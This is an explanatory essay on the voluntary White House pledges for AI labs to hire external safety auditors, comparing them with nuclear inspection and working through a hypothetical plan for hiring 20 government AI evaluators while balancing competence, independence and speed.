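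On 3 December the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

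| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Embedded AI evaluators | Auditors due by 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The government | Outside organisations | Firms or groups that each company chooses |
| Can the company refuse them? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Access | Set by regulation | Set by agreement | Not set by the pledges |
| Longest stay | Seven years at one plant | Six weeks or four months in two OpenAI pilots | Not set by the pledges |
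| Publication | Quarterly | Yes, after redaction | Not set by the pledges |
| Enforcement | Can start it | None | None |

The two AI schemes may overlap. Anthropic linked its work with METR to the same White House accord, so an embedded evaluator may also count as a company's auditor.

Who controls the payment matters more than who pays. Nuclear plants fund most of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, but unlike AI companies, they cannot choose their inspectors or stop paying after a bad report. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a system of outside experts to judge whether companies' safety plans work. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would also create a market for these experts' skills. If companies could choose their own judges in that market, the main weakness of the present schemes would remain.

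### Hiring 20 evaluators

Suppose a government needs to hire 20 people soon to test AI models. Fifty applicants could do the job without further training. Of these, 25 come from AI companies, 15 from safety organisations and 10 from neither. Half of those who get an offer accept, and they start within two months. Capable scientists from other fields are easy to find but need six months' training after joining.

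The first option is to hire the best applicants and disclose their ties. If ability is unrelated to background, the team will have about 10 people from companies, 6 from safety organisations and 4 from neither.

The second is to exclude anyone with such ties. Only 5 qualified people then accept, and they have to train 15 others.

The third is a mixed team. The government makes offers to all 10 applicants without ties and hires the 5 who accept. It adds 3 scientists from other fields and 12 people with ties, no more than 3 of them from any one organisation. An outside group repeats some of the tests.

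| | Open hiring with disclosure | Exclusion | Mixed team with outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence: qualified at the start | 20 | 5 | 17 |
| Independence: no ties | 4 | 20 | 8, plus the reviewers |
| Speed: whole team ready | 2 months | 8 months | 8 months, but 17 ready after 2 |

Exclusion looks best for independence, but most of the expertise needed to train new staff is in companies and safety organisations, so the government might end up depending on them for training instead of staff. Delay is another drawback. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2024) warned that slow hiring leaves jobs vacant for longer and risks losing applicants to other offers. Britain's special approvals for its AI institute show that a government can speed up hiring without giving up outside supervision.

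A partial exclusion could be worse than none. If the government barred only people from safety organisations, 25 of the remaining 35 qualified applicants would come from AI companies. Pruitt's rule at the EPA had the same flaw, because it kept scientists with EPA grants off advisory committees but allowed those with industry funding.

Recusal would cost the mixed team little. Even if nobody tested a former employer's model, at least 14 qualified people would be available for any test. The outside group should choose what to repeat at random, after the team has finished. If it repeats one test in five and the team has slanted five results in a company's favour, the chance that it repeats at least one of them is

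1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If reviewers repeat a random fifth of the tests, they have an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten slanted results, but only a 20 per cent chance of catching a single slanted result. They should therefore repeat every test on which a major decision depends, and choose at random among the rest.

On these assumptions, the mixed team is the best choice, though it costs more and requires companies to admit a second group of testers. In an emergency, the government could hire openly at first and add the reviewers and trainees later. The result depends most on the assumed shortage of qualified people without ties. If there were 40 of them instead of 10, about 20 would accept, and the government could exclude everyone with ties without losing any time. Training people before a government needs them would therefore make strict rules much easier to adopt.
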